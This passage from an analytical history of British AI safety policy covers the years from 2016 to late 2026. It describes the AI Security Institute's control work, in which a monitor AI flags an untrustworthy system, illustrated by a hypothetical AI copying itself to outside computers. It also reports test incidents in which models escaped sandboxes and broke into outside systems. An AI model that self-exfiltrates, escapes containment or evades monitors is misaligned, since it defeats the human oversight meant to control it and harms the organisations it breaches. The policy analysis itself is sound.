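Some of the people involved were researchers and advocates who had lobbied the government. Jade Leung, who had contributed to *Future Proof*, joined the new safety body. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience attended the summit, as did the Future of Life Institute, one of the four organisations that had asked MPs for a Warnock-style commission in 2016.

Others had links to Dominic Cummings. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI in 2023, had worked with Cummings at the Department for Education and on the Vote Leave campaign. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, chaired ARIA, the research agency Cummings had championed. The taskforce also followed the model of the Vaccine Taskforce, as James Phillips noted. These connections may explain how Sunak's office knew whom to contact and how to set up a new body quickly, but they don't show that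 Cummings's 2019 blog post persuaded anyone.

The official advisers had less to do with the turn to AI safety. Hogarth had not served on any of the earlier bodies. Marc Warner, a member of the AI Council, did tell the BBC in June 2023 that powerful general AI might eventually have to be banned, but by then the government was disbanding the council.

Demis Hassabis, who met Sunak in May, was already an adviser to the Office for AI. But he also ran one of the leading AI laboratories, so Sunak would surely have invited him anyway.

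The same doubt applies to the researchers. Few people anywhere had studied advanced AI risk by 2023, and the government would probably have recruited from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI even if it had never heard of *Future Proof*. The researchers' presence shows that earlier work had created a pool of specialists in Britain. Showing that they also caused the change of policy would require evidence that they had pressed for it inside government between March and June.

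### What the government reused

Ministers put the money into a new taskforce rather than enlarging the CDEI or the Office for AI, which may suggest that these earlier institutions had not prepared the way for it. The white paper had given regulators most of the work on AI, but the taskforce did its own testing and research.

What people asked for shows more continuity. The Bletchley declaration shares vocabulary with the 2021 strategy's sentence on non-aligned AGI, but this is weak evidence that officials were drawing on it, because researchers in many countries used the word "alignment". People also repeated several specific requests.

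| Request | Who made it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for alignment research | Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2016 | The Institute's alignment project, with up to £15 million |
| A commission like Mary Warnock's | Four research organisations, 2016 | A peer asked for one again in January 2026 |
| Advice on limits to AI's progression | MPs, 2016 | A backbench bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 |
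| A global summit on AI norms | Lords AI committee, 2018 | Bletchley Park, 2023, on safety only |
| A statutory public body on AI | DCMS, 2018, for the CDEI | Ministers announced the same intention for the Institute in January 2025 |
| Cross-government work on AI risk | National AI Strategy, 2021 | Central AI Risk Function, autumn 2023 |
| Independent checks on commercial systems | *Future Proof*, 2021 | The Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by January 2026 |

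The table makes the earlier years look more influential than they were, because it leaves out requests that nobody took up again, such as the one for a Defence Software Safety Authority. The delays were also long, about nine years for alignment research. An official paper from spring 2023 that cited the 2021 strategy or *Future Proof* as a reason to act would be much better evidence of influence than a resemblance.

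### Why it happened in 2023

The obvious rival explanation is that AI had improved. This would explain why the change closely followed the new models, why people who had doubted the danger changed their minds, and why other governments reacted at about the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the white paper, Anthony Giddens told peers in July that he had never seen anything like the pace of change, and the United States announced its own safety institute during the Bletchley summit. The white paper's lack of alarm fits this explanation slightly less well, but officials had drafted much of it before anyone could absorb what the new models meant.

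Other countries could see the same models, so new capabilities don't explain why Britain did more. By late 2026 the American institute received about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Donald Trump's opposition to AI guardrails explains some of that gap.

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of experts in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Ministers had funded the taskforce five weeks before the statement, and Sunak had met the three company heads six days before it, so it probably did not start the government's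 turn to AI safety. The statement came just before the summit announcement and may have contributed to it.

The letters had a more lasting effect on whom politicians could quote. In 2018 Tim Clement-Jones assured the Lords that his committee was not "of the school of Elon Musk". After May 2023 peers could cite Nobel laureates and the AI companies' own chief executives, and they were still quoting that month's statement in 2026.

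AI companies may have lobbied for voluntary tests as a substitute for law. That fits what happened much better than some critics' suspicion that large developers exaggerated the danger to get licensing rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford, because Britain didn't pass a licensing law. As late as September 2025 the Institute had no statutory powers, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has accused AI companies of lobbying governments to stall regulation. But British ministers had opposed AI-specific laws since 2018, before they took much interest in catastrophic risk, so they may have needed little persuasion.

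Brexit gave ministers another motive for hosting a summit, since Britain could no longer vote on the European Union's AI Act and needed a different way to influence the rules. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* describes how Britain tried to attract technology investment after Brexit by regulating more lightly than the EU. Mak, writing as the Conservative technology spokesman after his party had lost office, called staying out of the AI Act "a Brexit benefit" in *Labour is squandering Britain’s lead on the AI revolution*. In June 2023 Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

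The wish for a British role in AI explains why ministers wanted a summit in Britain and avoided a law. It explains less well why they chose safety as the subject, since they could have held a summit on AI in medicine or trade. Boris Johnson's government had the same wish in 2021, but it published an AI strategy aimed at growth.

The explanations are compatible, but new capabilities best explain the timing. Without them, it is hard to see why a government that had ignored its own sentence on AGI for 18 months would suddenly commit £100 million. The earlier years better explain why Britain could find willing specialists within months of deciding to recruit them.

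### Did the turn go too far?

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models. The committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and wanted more attention paid to the technology's opportunities, to copyright and to security risks that were already apparent. It also worried that big companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. Wendy Hall had made a related point about the taskforce to the committee in October 2023.

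Jeremy Silver told the same hearing that the summit had also taken officials away from other work on AI. A department has few people who understand AI, so moving them can delay other work even when the department has enough money.

One reply is that the work overlaps. Lord Leong, a Labour minister, told peers in January 2026 that the Institute's tests had helped companies strengthen their protections against cyberattacks (Hansard, 2026). He also argued that AI safety "is what unlocks opportunity", because businesses and consumers will not use systems they can't trust. This is plausible for a bank buying a chatbot, but he gave no evidence that research on superintelligence makes customers more likely to buy such products.

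Judging by the sums involved, safety is unlikely to have crowded out growth for long. Associated Press put the Institute's budget at about $80 million (£60 million) a year. Leong put the backing for a new unit to support British AI start-ups at about £500 million, enough to fund the Institute for around eight years.

The committee had doubted that the danger would materialise within three years, but had not denied that it existed. That period ends in February 2027, and the forecast has held so far. But the forecast was not a reason to delay research. Cotton-Barratt had made the same argument when the expected dates were much further away.

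### The Institute under a new name

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". Clement-Jones called the new name inexplicable and said it muddled two distinct concepts. Also in February, the government declined to sign the communiqué of the Paris AI summit, which was mostly about inclusivity and sustainability.

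The Institute kept two teams working on misaligned AI, although its name suggested that ministers had lost interest in the problem. The control team designs ways to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In one arrangement, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious behaviour for people to audit. If the imaginary bank had used this method, the monitor might have detected the system copying itself to outside computers and alerted staff before the copy was complete. The method fails if the monitor misses the behaviour or people cannot understand what they are auditing.

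The alignment team tries to make the system itself trustworthy by funding research into training methods that reward the behaviour people want. The House of Lords Library notes that these methods can work at scale only if they need little or no human oversight. Human marking, which is possible for a chatbot's answers, cannot cover every step of a system that works faster than people do.

The security services had also begun to discuss the danger publicly. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said the service needed to consider autonomous systems that might evade human control. He added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", much as MPs in 2016 had apologised for mentioning the *Terminator*. The government had also commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to respond to a loss of control. RAND's report of July 2025 recommended a shared definition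 of such an event and agreed procedures for escalating and containing one. In 2021, by contrast, the Cabinet Office had doubted that planning for unlikely existential risks was practicable.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and reorganised the government's work on AI again. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that he abolished DSIT, moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office and let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet. Hogarth, who still chaired the Institute, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, and Clifford called the decision "a big mistake". But the move put the Institute in the same department as the officials who plan for national emergencies, which might supply a link that peers found missing in 2021.

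### Superintelligence in the Lords, January 2026

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a short Lords debate on keeping advanced AI under control. Seven of the 13 speakers, including the minister, used the word "superintelligence" or "superintelligent", and three spoke of extinction. Nobody had done either in the longer debate of November 2018. Fairfax's question about control was bound to attract such speeches, but nobody had thought to ask it in 2018.

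Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. He thanked ControlAI for help with his speech, and Margaret Ritchie of Labour mentioned its briefings. By then ControlAI had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, a larger number than the APPG for Future Generations had recruited by 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is one of ControlAI's backers, and Des Browne helped lead its parliamentary campaign. Their involvement directly links the earlier network to the later debates and is a reason not to count every speech as an independent judgement.

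Some peers had other concerns. Natalie Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence without some kind of body. Beeban Kidron worried about British dependence on American companies. She thought AI would escape control "because we have designed systems in which no one is responsible". Reid had said something similar about software in 2018.

Dido Harding, a Conservative, asked for something like the Warnock inquiry. She said the Institute's scientists studied what models do, but nobody was deciding what models should do. Warnock's rule that researchers must not keep human embryos beyond 14 days was set when they could keep one alive for only a couple of days, and it had lasted 40 years. That precedent is a good answer to the complaint that a commission on AGI would have to reason about systems that don't exist. However, embryo researchers were not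 in a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Leong did not respond to the suggestion in the debate.

The main disagreement was about where to regulate. Leong said most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI had several levels, such as infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. Ministers had left the same question open in 2022.

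Clement-Jones's position had changed considerably since his committee's 2018 report, and he now wanted binding legislation in place before AGI or superintelligence arrived. Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), the Conservative AI minister at the time of the Bletchley summit, told the House that AGI had seemed a thought experiment when he first studied AI in 1999. A month before the debate, he had called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, although his own government had relied on voluntary measures.

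### The missing AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in weaker terms. In March 2025 a minister said the government was refining its proposals and would consult on them. By June, according to the *Guardian*, ministers had postponed a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs she was thinking of specific areas instead of "a big all-encompassing bill". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) criticised the continued lack of a bill or consultation that spring.

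The pressure increased that summer. In July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes these incidents as the background to a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. The bill would ban developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence, and let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could contribute to it.

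The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. A system qualifies if it could seriously harm national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This avoids arguments over whether a machine is cleverer than people in every field. But a specialised hacking program that could disable the police's computers might qualify, although nobody would call it superintelligent. A developer might also build a system before discovering that it met the definition, so the powers over precursors would probably matter more than the ban itself.

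More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

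The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Lords AI committee and the CDEI had preferred to rely on existing regulators. The government rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down an AI model in an emergency. In its February 2024 guidance, it had told regulators that it was "vital to be able to intervene" in AI systems and potentially interrupt them. Ministers can hold both positions if they expect companies to interrupt the systems, but that leaves nobody to act if a company refuses or has lost control.

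Narayan then claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Narayan therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer Breese interviewed, said the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but such training is unlikely to be a crime, and a developer can buy licences. A company could also train its model abroad, where British copyright law wouldn't stop it.

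Burnham sounded much more alarmed on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He was drawing on advice from the Institute's two directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the Institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

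Prime Minister Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair himself. This answered the Bishop of Chester's 2017 question about where the subject was "owned in the corridors of government". The Budget had also provided another £500 million. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists testing frontier AI alongside cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of the money is for advanced AI risk.

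Burnham relied on persuasion with the companies, asking them to be transparent and offering the Institute's help with independent evaluation. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centres under tougher security rules and requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but he did not announce a bill on AI itself. He hoped instead for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November.
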